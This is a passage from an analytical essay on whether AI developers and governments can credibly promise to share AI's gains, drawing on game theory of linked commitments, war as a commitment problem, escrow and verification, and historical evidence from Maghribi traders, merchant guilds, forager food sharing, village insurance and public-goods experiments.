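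The first promise can't support the second if the strong partner wins too large a share. The first beneficiary could get up to 9 a year in a deal of its own. If it also got 9 inside the pool, the developer would gain 13 by breaking both promises and lose only 10.8, so the second promise would fail again. Levin finds the same with employees. A worker's claim on future gains gives that worker a reason to perform, but it can't back the firm's promises to anyone else. Collective commitments therefore work best when the firm keeps a large part of the gains.

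Joint agreements help most when the partners could replace one another. If twenty countries can all host data centres, a developer that breaks its promise to one can expand in another, so each separate promise is weak. Acting together, the twenty could close every site. Where each partner supplies something essential that no one else can, separate deals may hold just as well, because each partner can stop the whole project.

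Adding members does not by itself make a pool stronger. With a hundred beneficiaries like the second one, the developer would gain 400 and lose 180 by paying nobody, the same ratio as with one. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studies companies that compete in several markets and keep prices high by threatening each other with price wars. When the markets are identical, linking the threats does not help the companies keep prices high.

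Linking markets can help firms keep an agreement when the markets differ. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example in which two firms can keep prices high in one market if their discount factor is at least 0.5. In a second market, where the future counts for less, they need about 0.71. If they link the two markets, a discount factor of about 0.62 is enough to keep prices high in both.

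A fund of only countries with little to withhold would be no harder to cheat than any one of them alone. To be harder to cheat, the fund needs some members whose cooperation is worth much more to the developer than the share they receive. Those members also have the most to gain by leaving, since the first beneficiary gets 4 in the pool and could get 9 outside it.

Payers that can absorb one loss but not several are an exception. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* finds that if each further loss of profit hurts more than the last, linking promises across markets always helps, and may make them hold in every market when none would hold alone. A laboratory with large debts might survive losing one partner but go bankrupt if it lost three.

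Two parties can also link several promises without a common pool. The United States and the UAE, for example, could treat a breach on chips as a breach on investment. *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition* (Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga, 2021) shows that this kind of link does little unless each side has more than enough reason to keep its promise on a different matter. If Washington were tempted to break its promises on both chips and investment, linking the two would not help. The paper studies two companies that lead the Israeli markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee, and estimates that linking the two markets could raise prices only slightly.

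### The cost of being tied to everyone

A more binding promise is harder to change when circumstances change. For decades, Hewlett-Packard and IBM had a reputation for never laying off good workers. Levin recounts that when market conditions forced layoffs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, both companies faced widespread discontent among the remaining employees.

Microsoft avoided the problem with some workers by promising them less. It employed thousands of long-serving temporary workers, often on the same projects as regular staff, but gave them orange badges instead of blue ones and didn't invite them to the company picnic. The head of a firm that supplied some of them said that when such an assignment ended, there was no sense of broken trust.

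A sharing fund would face the same problem. Suppose the second beneficiary's government starts stealing the money and the developer stops paying it. If there is a one-in-five chance that the first beneficiary mistakes this for a breach and leaves, the developer's expected loss is a fifth of 54, or 10.8. The second relationship brings the developer only 0.2 a year, so even a 2% yearly chance of having to stop payments this way would remove its reason to link the two promises.

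Accidents spread in the same way. In another of Thomas's examples, each of two relationships has a one-in-four chance of breaking down by mistake. If they are separate, both survive 56% of the time and both collapse 6% of the time. If a breakdown in one also ends the other, both collapse 44% of the time.

The first beneficiary could reduce this loss by responding less drastically. In a case Levin considers, the remaining worker can't tell whether a layoff was necessary, so the worker has to quit just often enough that the firm gains nothing by falsely claiming it was.

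In the sharing example, a false excuse would gain the developer 4 and lose it 1.8, so the first beneficiary needs to impose a further loss of only 2.2, which it could do by suspending its own cooperation for about five months. The developer would bear this loss even when its excuse was true, but 2.2 is much less than 54. A fund that wants to keep its payers should therefore agree in advance on which reasons justify stopping a payment and on a limited penalty for doubtful cases.

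Levin also proves that a firm facing possible layoffs never needs more than two groups, a stable core and a second group that includes everyone it might have to lay off. For AI, that would mean one fund for payments meant to be permanent and separate deals for projects that may end.

### When the developer no longer needs anyone

All of this assumes that the beneficiaries' cooperation keeps its value. A developer with a powerful enough AI might design its own chips, run its own mines and defend its own sites. In the example, both promises fail if the total value of cooperation drops from 14.2 to below about 8.9. If it drops to zero, a hundred beneficiaries acting together can take no more from the developer than one acting alone.

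The prospect of such a change weakens the promise beforehand, though perhaps less than one would expect. If each year brings a 10% chance that the developer stops needing anyone, it behaves as if its discount factor were 0.81, and the joined promises still hold. They fail only when the yearly chance passes about 37%. A known date is much worse, because in the last year before it the developer has no reason to pay, so the beneficiaries have no reason to cooperate. The developer then gains no future cooperation by paying in the year before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the promise fails from the start.

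States face a similar problem when one is about to overtake another. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described several ways in which states that can't bind themselves to a deal may end up fighting, even though both would prefer some settlement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of these conflicts.

Suppose two states are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. The declining state can expect 40% of the total if it fights now, which is half of the 80% that would survive. If its rival's chance of winning is about to rise to 80%, the rival will soon reject any settlement that gives it less than the 64% it could expect from war. That leaves the declining state at most 36%, so if it cares mostly about the long run, it fights now. Both states would have preferred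 an even split, but the rising state can't credibly promise to honour one later. If the rival's chance were going to rise only to 70%, the declining state could expect 44% by waiting, and there would be no war.

In this example, the shift causes a war only if it exceeds 25 percentage points. Speed matters because the rising state can compensate the other only with what it hands over before the shift. If the shift happens within a year, that is at most one year's output, which is small compared with everything that comes after. A slower shift allows many years of compensation.

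Powell also discusses bargaining over sources of power, such as territory. Small concessions need not lead to war, but giving up a strategic mountain pass can, because the loser's position collapses all at once. A state that closed its AI programme in return for a promised income might be making the same kind of concession as giving up the pass.

It is uncertain whether AI will shift power this abruptly. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large, rapid economic shifts between states as exceedingly rare. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that AI would provoke preventive war, partly because policymakers with no experience of such a system are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The same disbelief would also make a sharing agreement less likely, because a government that doesn't expect the shift will not bargain for a share while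 it still can.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It separates two difficulties that apply equally to a promise to pay.

A fixed penalty deters a promiser less as the promiser grows richer. A $10 billion penalty is a strong deterrent to a company that earns $20 billion a year, but not to one that earns $2 trillion. The leaders who made the promise may also leave office, or want different things once they have overwhelming power. Reputation is a weak safeguard too, since voters may not punish a president who breaks a promise to a foreign rival and makes the country richer.

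Patell and Guest are still not entirely pessimistic. The other side may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect it to be temporary, in which case a promise only has to be believable for a while. That helps more with preventing a war than with sharing wealth. A rival may hold back from attacking because it thinks it will probably be safe, but a country needs more certainty than that to rely on a transfer to pay pensions.

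### Temporary power and lasting claims

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) applies similar reasoning to the rich and poor within one country. In its model, a rich elite sets taxes, and a poor majority can threaten revolution only in some years. The elite pays the majority in those years and stops when the threat passes.

Suppose a poor person earns 20 a year, the elite can add at most 30, and a revolution would be worth 40 a year to her. The elite pays only in years when there is a threat of revolution. If that happens in one year out of ten and the discount factor is 0.9, her prospects without a revolution are worth the same as a steady income of about 26, so she revolts. If it happens in eight years out of ten, they are worth about 45, and she accepts the payments. When threats are rare, the elite can prevent a revolution only by giving the poor the vote,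 because the majority then sets the tax itself and collects the 30 every year.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes there rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the 1832 reform, and that their evidence contains other errors.

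The model suggests that leverage a country can use regularly is worth more than great leverage it can use only once. A developer that has to come back every few years for new chips, land or electricity has a reason to keep paying the countries that supply them. A country whose only leverage is its signature on one treaty should ask for something lasting in return, such as ownership or a vote.

### The case for spreading ownership early

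Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, object that the Windfall Clause takes effect only after one company has become extraordinarily rich. By then, they argue, the company might be able to overturn the commitment, get around it or ignore it. They prefer "predistribution", which spreads the means of earning income before the gains arrive.

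They also understate what the clause would raise, calculating that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of those profits. At the clause's illustrative rates, the company would actually give away 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of its profits. Giving away about ten times as much would also give the company a much stronger reason to escape the clause.

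Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that citizens now have some power over governments because governments depend on their work and taxes. If AI produced most of the wealth, citizens would become recipients whom the state could ignore. A basic income introduced at that point would go to people with almost no power to defend it.

One precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. Proposals for AI include public computing power, training and company shares. A trucking firm, for instance, might give shares to a public fund in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and the fund could pass some of those shares on to the drivers.

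*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives an economic reason to focus on ownership. Once AI can do every essential task, thinking becomes plentiful and the scarce input is physical capital, such as chips and robots. In the paper's framework, the share of income that goes to this capital rises towards 100%, so only policies that reach its owners or its earnings can reduce inequality. Both giving everyone shares and taxing capital to fund a basic income would do this. The framework compares the policies' effects while they last, so it doesn't show which would be harder to abolish.

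The history Huang and Manning cite supports the political argument less than they suggest. Their essay for the Collective Intelligence Project notes that the American government broke up the Bell telephone company, whose revenue had never reached 2% of US GDP, and that Britain nationalised the East India Company, which had its own armies. These cases suggest that governments can overpower very rich companies. The greater danger may be a government that controls the wealth and no longer needs its citizens, or never needed the foreigners hoping for a share.

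Trammell and Ho reply to this kind of pessimism that rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, because the payers hold one another to it. Suppose five robot-owners each gain 100 a year from trading with the others and each pay 10 a year to the public. If the other four would stop trading with anyone who didn't pay, an owner who refused would save 10 but lose future gains, net of payments, worth 810 at an annual discount factor of 0.9. That threat could keep the owners paying even if the public had no power. But if all five agreed to stop paying and keep trading, each would gain 10 a year, and nobody else could stop them.

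This reply is fairly strong within a democracy. Pensioners have votes, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them one day. The reply is much weaker across borders, where recipients have no vote and few taxpayers expect to be in their place. Early ownership therefore matters most for countries that would otherwise depend on foreign taxpayers, but these countries are also the least able to obtain it.

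### Shares, and limits on selling them

Once the developer has handed over shares, breaking the promise means taking away something people already own, and other shareholders will wonder whether they are next. The threat of collective punishment by investors therefore helps keep the promise. As in any pool, this protection depends on members being different. A village's small holding is safer because pension funds and billionaires hold the same class of shares.

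A promise to share that no court can enforce is only as strong as the developer's need for investors and the host government's respect for property. Once a company can pay for everything from its own earnings, an investor boycott no longer threatens it. Foreign shareholders are the most exposed, because the courts that protect their holdings belong to the country that would gain by seizing the shares.

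The recipients might also sell their claims too soon, as most Russians did with their vouchers in the 1990s. Trammell and Ho note that limits on selling could extend to borrowing against future payments, much as American law already stops people from borrowing against Social Security. Forethought suggests a cap, which might stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

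Such limits protect people from a bad bargain, but they don't make the payer any more likely to pay. They also stop a family from selling its claim, or borrowing against it, to buy a house.

The law can also obstruct early deals. Forethought explains that in most common-law countries, a person generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If two people agreed today to share whatever their governments might give them from an AI windfall, a court would probably not enforce the agreement. They would have to rely on private arrangements, which become weaker as the sums grow.

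### Deposits held by someone else

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds money or property and hands it over to the beneficiary if the promiser defaults. A modest deposit can be enough to secure a promise that would otherwise narrowly fail. In the example, the second beneficiary's separate deal fails because the developer gains 4 by not paying and loses only 1.8. If the developer would also forfeit a deposit of 2.2, it would have no reason to stop paying.

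The deposit has to be far larger once the developer no longer needs anyone's cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.9, paying 8 a year forever costs 80 in today's terms, so the developer will keep paying only if it would otherwise forfeit at least 80. But a deposit of 80 is worth as much as the whole stream of payments, so the developer could hand over the 80 at the start instead.

Forethought identifies a more basic limit, which is that escrow can't hold wealth that nobody has yet. If AI makes a company a hundred times richer, its earlier wealth covers only a small part of what it promised. Depositing shares partly avoids this because their value grows with the company. Whoever holds the deposit must also remain beyond the developer's control. Patell and Guest list escrow among their more speculative mechanisms.

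### Growing in step

Two great powers could try to prevent either of them from becoming strong enough to cheat. Forethought describes a deal in which both sides grow at the same pace, watch each other, and respond to small violations before they become large ones. The deal works only if each side can see the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. In Powell's terms, it keeps every shift in power small enough that bargaining doesn't break down.

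The Soviet–American arms treaties worked roughly this way, with satellites and on-site inspections used to verify compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side would stay vulnerable to the other and have less to gain by breaking the agreement.

AI may be harder to monitor than missiles. Forethought worries that a state could secretly build up the technology it needed to break away. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* presents a more hopeful view. In its simple model of two blocs, cooperation preserves the balance of power and racing risks a catastrophe for both. But it also warns that agreements relying on verification alone could become unstable.

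The powers also agree about how bad a disaster would be, and some researchers think that makes enforcement easier. Katzke and Futerman argue that if leaders understood how dangerous a race to superintelligence was, fear of restarting it might be enough to enforce an agreement. *The Closing Window (2026)* argues that credible deterrence is necessary, possibly including military force in extreme cases, but warns that leaders might not commit to it. It also argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own programmes would probably be willing to enforce the same restraint on others.

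Fear of disaster can support a promise not to train dangerous AI, but it does little to support a promise to pay. China would be in danger if the United States secretly trained a dangerous system, but it would lose nothing if the United States stopped sending money to Bolivia.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* proposes an executive council that would start with only the United States and China, each free to check compliance for itself. That might work for an agreement to restrain AI development, but if a fund for sharing the gains were run the same way, its beneficiaries would depend on two countries that could agree to stop paying.

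### AI systems as enforcers

Forethought suggests that advanced AI could make promises binding. Each side could hand some decisions to systems built to retaliate against a breach in proportion to its size, even when retaliating no longer served that side's interests. Each could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. In the sharing example, a party that broke its promise would then still lose something, even after the beneficiaries' cooperation had become worthless to it.

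The other side would need to know that the system worked as described. A government could show inspectors one version and run another, or keep a hidden way to switch it off. Faulty enforcement would also be dangerous, because a system built to carry out punishments even if the government changed its mind would carry out mistaken ones too.

The two powers could instead build one enforcer together, such as an impartial military force controlled by AI systems bound to the treaty. An enforcer strong enough to make a superpower comply would give great power to whoever captured it, but Forethought thinks joint design could in principle make the enforcer's motives easy to verify and impossible to tamper with.

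A more conventional option is to merge functions gradually, as European states did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Neither side could then break away without losing something it needed, which would restore the usual reason to keep a promise. The merger would have to happen while both sides still had something to contribute.

Forethought is unsure whether any mix of these devices would keep great powers to a deal, but is more hopeful than not. The devices would also be largely untested if the two sides signed early.

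## Evidence from traders, villages and experiments

Merchants, farmers and hunters have often had to rely on one another where no court could help them, and records of their arrangements show which kinds of promise people tend to keep. In a 1965 essay, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins divided such arrangements into pooling and reciprocity. In pooling, members of a group put goods into a common store, and someone divides them up. In reciprocity, two parties give to each other. Pooling corresponds to a common fund and reciprocity to a two-party arrangement, though Sahlins noted that pooling also involves reciprocity, because members draw on the store partly because they helped fill it.

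Few real groups use only one of the two. Several of the most successful traded in pairs and pooled only the punishment of cheats.

### The Maghribi traders

In the 11th century, Jewish merchants from North Africa, known as the Maghribi traders, traded across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who sold them and sent back the money. The agent could lie about the sale price, which the merchant could not see, or simply keep the goods. Historians know about these traders from hundreds of letters that survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

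About three quarters of the Maghribi traders' agency relationships were "formal friendships", in which two merchants handled each other's goods without pay. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) argued that a wider coalition of traders kept these pairs honest. Members passed on news about one another's conduct, and an agent who cheated one of them could expect no more work from the rest.

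Greif argues that even merchants who lost nothing have a reason to shun a known cheat, because he is a worse risk for every employer. Suppose an agent earns 10 a year, has a discount factor of 0.9, and has a one-in-two chance each year of losing his employer by accident, perhaps because a trade route shifts. An agent with a good name finds another employer at once, so his future earnings are worth 90 to him today. If nobody else will hire a known cheat, his future earnings are worth only about 8, because they end with his present job. The cheat would therefore steal a cargo worth 20, while the agent with a good name would not. Merchants avoid the cheat out of self-interest, as long as each expects the others to do the same.

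The letters show this happening. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was suspected of embezzling another Maghribi's money, and he believed a former partner was ashamed even to receive his letters. Another trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold a partner's pepper early and his own later at a better price. He had no legal duty to share the difference and was planning to reduce their dealings, but he shared it anyway, presumably with other traders in mind.

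Abūn's case also shows that collective punishment can do lasting harm when the charge is doubtful. He eventually cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network.

### Genoa's separate contracts

Greif compares the Maghribis with the merchants of 12th-century Genoa, who relied more on contracts, courts and the threat of losing a particular employer. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) gives figures for both groups.

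| | Maghribi traders | Genoese traders |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who worked both as merchants and as agents | 71% | 21% |
| Use of outsiders | About 2% of agents were Muslim | Non-Genoese carried or received at least 18% of the money sent abroad through agents, 1155–64 |
| Usual agreement | Unpaid mutual service | A contract before a notary |
| News of disputes | Filled about 15% of the content of letters, with other talk of traders' conduct | Rarely went beyond the parties |

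The two rows of percentages fit his theory. A Maghribi agent who was also a merchant had his own goods in other members' hands. They could withhold payment if he cheated, so his capital served as a deposit. An outsider had less to lose, because he did not expect the group to hire him again. However, the measures of outsiders are not directly comparable, and the Genoese figure comes from records made in Genoa, which would tend to understate the use of foreigners.

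The Maghribi system supported trade very well inside the group but poorly beyond it. Maghribi traders thought trade with Christian Europe was especially profitable, yet they rarely used European Jews as agents. Genoa's system worked better with strangers, if a court would hear disputes. Greif declines to say which system was more efficient at the time, because the surviving records don't allow a test.

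### The dispute over the evidence

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the Maghribis used the courts to enforce agency agreements, much as European merchants did. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally, but they say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

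Greif's reply examines the cases one by one. Edwards and Ogilvie took Abūn's letter to refer to an accusation in a court of law, but the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. Greif finds at most four disputes over agency among Maghribis that went to court in all the sources his critics cite. In a collection of 745 documents, at most six court records (under 1%) concern such disputes. Formal friendship, the most common arrangement, also gave merchants the least legal protection.

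Greif points out that the number of lawsuits can't measure a court's influence, since an effective court may hear few cases because nobody dares to cheat. His better evidence is that the courts had limited powers. The Jewish court could not independently check an agent's report or force him to stand trial, and it awarded no damages. In one case from 1085, a merchant turned to the court only after pursuing a former partner for about ten years.

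The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Greif accepts that the Maghribis went to court, where judges registered agreements, settled accounts and made misconduct public, and his critics accept that reputation mattered beyond the two parties to a deal. Goldberg (2011) takes a middle position in *Making Reputation Work*, arguing that the business community helped to enforce agreements, but not in the way Greif proposed. In a later book on the same merchants, Goldberg (2012) describes them using both gossip and legal mechanisms.

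Whether the group had a clear boundary may matter less than either side assumed. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, read more than 200 of the letters and found clusters of traders who knew one another well, joined by a smaller number of links between trading centres. News collected in each cluster and travelled along the links. Connecting each of 100 traders directly to all the others would take 4,950 links. If they lived in ten towns of ten, with everyone in a town connected and one link between each pair of towns, 495 links would be enough for news to reach everyone. Bernstein concludes that private enforcement can work without the small, close-knit group that legal scholars had long believed it needed.

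### Merchant guilds and the boycott

The Maghribis were disciplining their equals, but merchants who travelled to a foreign city faced a ruler with soldiers, who could promise them safety and then seize their goods. Their position was closer to that of a small country dealing with a dominant developer. Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast studied this problem in 1994, and *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* is the version in Greif's later book.

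A robbed merchant can refuse to come back, and the ruler then loses the tax that merchant would have paid. This threat protects merchants while they are few. As trade grows towards its most valuable level, each extra merchant adds less value, until the last one adds none. The ruler can then rob that merchant without losing any worthwhile future income.

Suppose that trade with *x* merchants is worth 20*x* − 0.1*x*² a year, which peaks at 1,000 with 100 merchants. The ruler takes 10% of this in tax and spends half the tax on protecting the merchants. His discount factor is 0.6, so losing 1 a year from next year onwards is as bad for him as losing 1.5 today. If a guild exists, it calls a boycott when it discovers that he has cheated merchants, and its chance of discovering this equals the share he has cheated.

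| | 50 merchants | 100 merchants |
|---|---|---|
| Value of trade each year | 750 | 1,000 |
| Ruler's saving from not protecting one merchant | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ruler's loss if only that merchant stays away | 0.76 | Less than 0.01 |
| Ruler's expected loss from a guild boycott | 1.13 | 0.75 |

When merchants deal with the ruler separately, honest trade stops growing at about 50 merchants, but with a guild it can reach 100. The guild's threat has to meet the same condition as the threat that keeps a developer paying, with the cost of protection as the payment and the tax as the value of cooperation. With a guild, the ruler weighs what he would save by withholding protection against the average merchant's future tax rather than the last merchant's.

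Ordinary gossip is not enough to deter the ruler from cheating. If five merchants in the example stayed away for every one cheated, the ruler would lose about 0.19, which is less than the gain from cheating. The book chapter proves that honest trade can't reach its most valuable level if the number of merchants who react is only proportional to the number cheated.

Merchants are tempted to break a boycott because, once most of them have left, each one who returns is so valuable to the ruler that the ruler can credibly promise to treat him well. According to the 1994 theory, a guild must therefore be able to punish its own members. Many guilds could, because they controlled valuable privileges at home, such as the sole right to retail trade in a town, and could expel a merchant who broke a boycott. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) argues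 instead that a guild needs the power to limit its membership but no internal means of enforcement.

The history of the German merchants in Bruges suggests that some form of discipline helps a group act together. In 1280 they joined most of the other foreign merchants in moving their trade to another town, and Bruges came to terms after two years. It then kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored those it had made to the Germans, whose local office had no authority over merchants back in the German towns. Those towns learned to act together. In 1284 they boycotted Norway, posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers, and shut out the merchants of Bremen for refusing to take part. A German boycott of Bruges from 1307 to 1309 succeeded without the other foreigners. In 1358 the towns, by then a formal league called the Hansa, boycotted Bruges again, and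 the city offered Cologne special privileges. The league had threatened to permanently expel any town that disobeyed, and Cologne refused the offer.

Boycotts could also fail. Genoa stopped trading with Tabriz, in Persia, after its ruler confiscated Genoese goods in 1340. He promised compensation and good treatment, and the merchants went back, but they suffered robbery and murder and lost goods worth 200,000 lire.

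These episodes are also selected from a long history, and many economic historians see guilds mainly as cartels that won privileges for their members. The book argues that powerful rulers would have been unlikely to help foreigners organise unless they also gained from the extra trade. Both views can be right, because the home monopoly that kept members loyal to a boycott also raised prices for their neighbours.

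This evidence is useful for AI because the merchants never pooled their goods. A hundred countries with separate deals for chips, land or power could keep those deals and join only in a promise to suspend them together. The league would still need to give its members something they would hate to lose, since a developer under boycott would make one of them a generous offer, as Bruges did.

### Sharing food

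Hunter-gatherers come closest to pooling the goods themselves. Kaplan and Hill (1985), in *Food Sharing among Ache Foragers*, recorded who acquired food and who ate it on foraging trips by the Ache of eastern Paraguay. About three quarters of what people ate came from outside their nuclear family, and hunters rarely ate meat from their own kills.

Luck explains much of this. An Ache hunter came home with nothing on about 40% of days. If two such hunters share and their luck is independent, both fail on 16% of days. If ten share, all fail on about one day in 10,000. A large animal also provides more meat than one family can finish, and in a small camp everybody can see who has caught what.

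The best hunters put more into the pool than they got back. *It's a Wonderful Life* (Gurven and colleagues, 2000) found that Ache who had produced and shared more than average received more food, from more people, when they were ill or injured. Their giving therefore also worked as a kind of insurance against illness and injury.

When the same people lived on a permanent reservation, where the group was larger, the diet steadier and food easier to hide, they mostly exchanged food between pairs of families instead of pooling it across the group. Gurven and colleagues found in a 2001 study that much of the food there went to a few other families, usually close relatives, and that families gave more to those who gave more to them.

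People in most places do repay those who give to them, but only loosely. Gurven (2004), in *To Give and to Give Not*, reviewed the evidence on foragers and small-scale farmers and found that repayment, kinship, the wish to show off and pressure from hungry neighbours each explained some of the sharing. Jaeggi and Gurven (2013) later combined studies of 32 populations of humans and other primates and found a correlation between giving and receiving of 0.20 to 0.48, depending on how strictly they measured it. What one party had received therefore explained 4% to 23% of the variation in what it gave.

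### Insurance in villages

Farming villages face a similar problem over a longer period, since one family's crop may fail while its neighbour's does not. If a village pooled its risk completely, each family's consumption would rise and fall with the village average, and a family's own bad luck would affect its consumption only by lowering that average. *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (Townsend, 1994) tested this in three poor villages in southern India.

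Townsend tested for full insurance in three villages and rejected it statistically, but the results came surprisingly close to it. Household consumption moved with the village average, and a family's own income, sickness or unemployment in a given year had little further effect. In one of the villages, the landless were less well insured than their neighbours.

A family that stores grain in good years and eats it in bad ones will also have steady consumption without any help, so this pattern does not prove that the villages were pooling. Ravallion and Chaudhuri argued in a 1997 comment that Townsend's way of measuring consumption had made insurance look more complete than it was.

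Fafchamps and Lund (2000), in *Risk-Sharing Networks in Rural Philippines*, studied detailed records of gifts, loans and asset sales from about 200 rural households. Misfortune strongly affected the gifts and informal loans a family received but had little effect on its sales of livestock and grain. The help came mainly from friends and relatives, and Fafchamps and Lund found no sign of insurance at the level of the whole village. Some kinds of misfortune drew more help than others.

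Much of that help took the form of interest-free loans. In *Risk sharing and quasi credit*, Fafchamps explains why loans may hold up better than a pure pool. A family with a good harvest has to give part of it to the pool and trust that others will help it one day, so it is tempted to leave. A loan gives it something back sooner. If a family with a discount factor of 0.9 gives away 10, it loses 10. If it lends 10 and expects 8 back next year, it loses only 2.8 in today's terms, so a much smaller expectation of future help is enough to keep it in the arrangement.

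Personal networks are seriously flawed as insurance because people don't tend to choose the partners who would insure them best. Fafchamps and Gubert (2006), in *The Formation of Risk Sharing Networks*, found that people in the rural Philippines linked up mainly with those who lived near them, and that differences in age and wealth also mattered. Households were no more likely to form a link if their incomes tended to fall at different times. A farmer would gain most from a partner whose income doesn't depend on the same rain, but the person he trusts is often a relative who lives nearby.

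Gifts of AI access or money between allied states would probably follow the same pattern. A government would share with partners it already trusted, and a poor country without powerful allies would be in the position of a Filipino household without relatives. A common fund is supposed to reach those countries, and the Philippine evidence suggests that existing ties won't produce one on their own.

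### Laboratory games

Historical groups differ in too many ways for anyone to be sure what held them together. Experimenters can change one rule at a time, and most use some version of the public-goods game. Each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens, and contributions usually decline as the game goes on.

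Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people choose the rules they played under. Seven groups of 12 students played for 30 rounds, and at the start of each round every player joined one of two communities. In both, each player had 20 tokens and could put any of them into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the community's members. If all 12 joined the same community and gave everything, each got back 32 tokens, but each token returned only about 0.13 to the person who gave it.

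In one of the communities, players could also respond to the others' contributions by spending a token to take three away from another member or to give that member one. About 37% of players chose this community in the first round. By the last round more than 90% had joined it and were giving nearly all their tokens, while contributions in the other community had fallen to almost nothing. Members of the sanctioning community earned less at first, because punishment cost money to both the punisher and the punished. They soon earned more, because once newcomers had learned to contribute, the threat of punishment was enough to keep them contributing.

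This is encouraging for a common fund with penalties, because people who first avoided one later chose it freely. But players had to choose one of the two communities and could not take the tokens and leave altogether, as a developer could.

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, tested whether dealings between pairs could keep people contributing to a common pot. The 192 participants played in fixed groups of four for 50 rounds. After each round of contributions, players in some groups could reward any of the other three individually, paying 4 units to give that player 12. In other groups, they could punish instead, paying 4 units to take 12 away. A third set of groups could do both, and a control group could do neither.

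Rewards were as effective as punishment at keeping contributions up, and players earned more with rewards. In groups that could use both, rewarding raised contributions and earnings, while punishing lowered earnings and had no effect on contributions.

The game's payoffs help explain the strength of rewards. If all four players gave their full 20 units to the pot, each gained 12 in a round. If each pair also rewarded each other, every player gained 8 from each of three partners, or 24 in all. This was twice the gain from the pot, so a player who gave nothing risked losing the larger sum to save part of the smaller one. Joined promises work similarly in Levin's theory, where a firm's most valuable relationships secure its weaker ones.

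Rewards seem to need that extra value to sustain contributions. In Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), rewards that only moved money from one player to another raised contributions at first, but the increase did not last. Two-party deals might therefore help sustain a fund for sharing AI's gains if the deals create new wealth, as a well-placed data centre does, and if the partners would withdraw them from a developer that stopped paying into the fund.

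Later work supports the general finding more firmly than it supports any ranking of rewards and punishments. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) combined 187 estimates and found that both raise cooperation by a moderate amount, with no reliable difference between them. Punishment's effect on earnings is much less predictable. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied the rules across 360 conditions with about 7,100 participants. Punishment usually raised contributions, but depending on the rules it made groups up to 43% better off or up to 44% worse off. The best predictor of its effect on earnings was whether players could talk to each other.

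The effect of punishment also varies by culture. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with student groups in 16 places. In some, players often punished those who had contributed most, and the option to punish then did little to increase cooperation. A world fund would have members from all of these places.

### How far AI developers and states resemble these groups

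In every group whose members generally kept their promises, people could find out who had broken one. The Maghribis wrote letters, the Ache could see the meat, and the experimenters displayed each contribution on a screen. With AI, this is true of only some promises. Everybody will know whether a developer has paid, but few outsiders can tell whether it has reported its profits honestly, and hardly any can see what its unreleased models can do. In the Gulf deals, the stronger side gets most of the information.

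These groups were either small or well connected. The leading AI developers are as few as the players in a laboratory group, but some are Chinese and some American, and they have no shared synagogue or home town through which a bad reputation would spread. There are far too many beneficiary states to form a close-knit group, but they could still follow the Maghribi pattern in Bernstein's account, with regional blocs that share news internally and a few links between them. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations already have the staff and regular meetings for this, but they have much less power than the Hansa had to discipline a member that accepts a private offer.

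Developers and states deal with each other repeatedly now, but that may not last. Even among the Maghribis, agents seem to have cheated when a single gain was unusually large or when they were leaving trade. Greif describes a merchant who sent his brother to Fustat with a very large sum. The brother became the student of an alchemist who ran off in debt, and the authorities seized the goods. In an experiment by Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), students kept contributing to a common pot while they expected later rounds in which others could reward a good reputation, and contributed less once they knew that no such rounds were left. A developer that expected to need nobody would likewise have little to gain from a good reputation.

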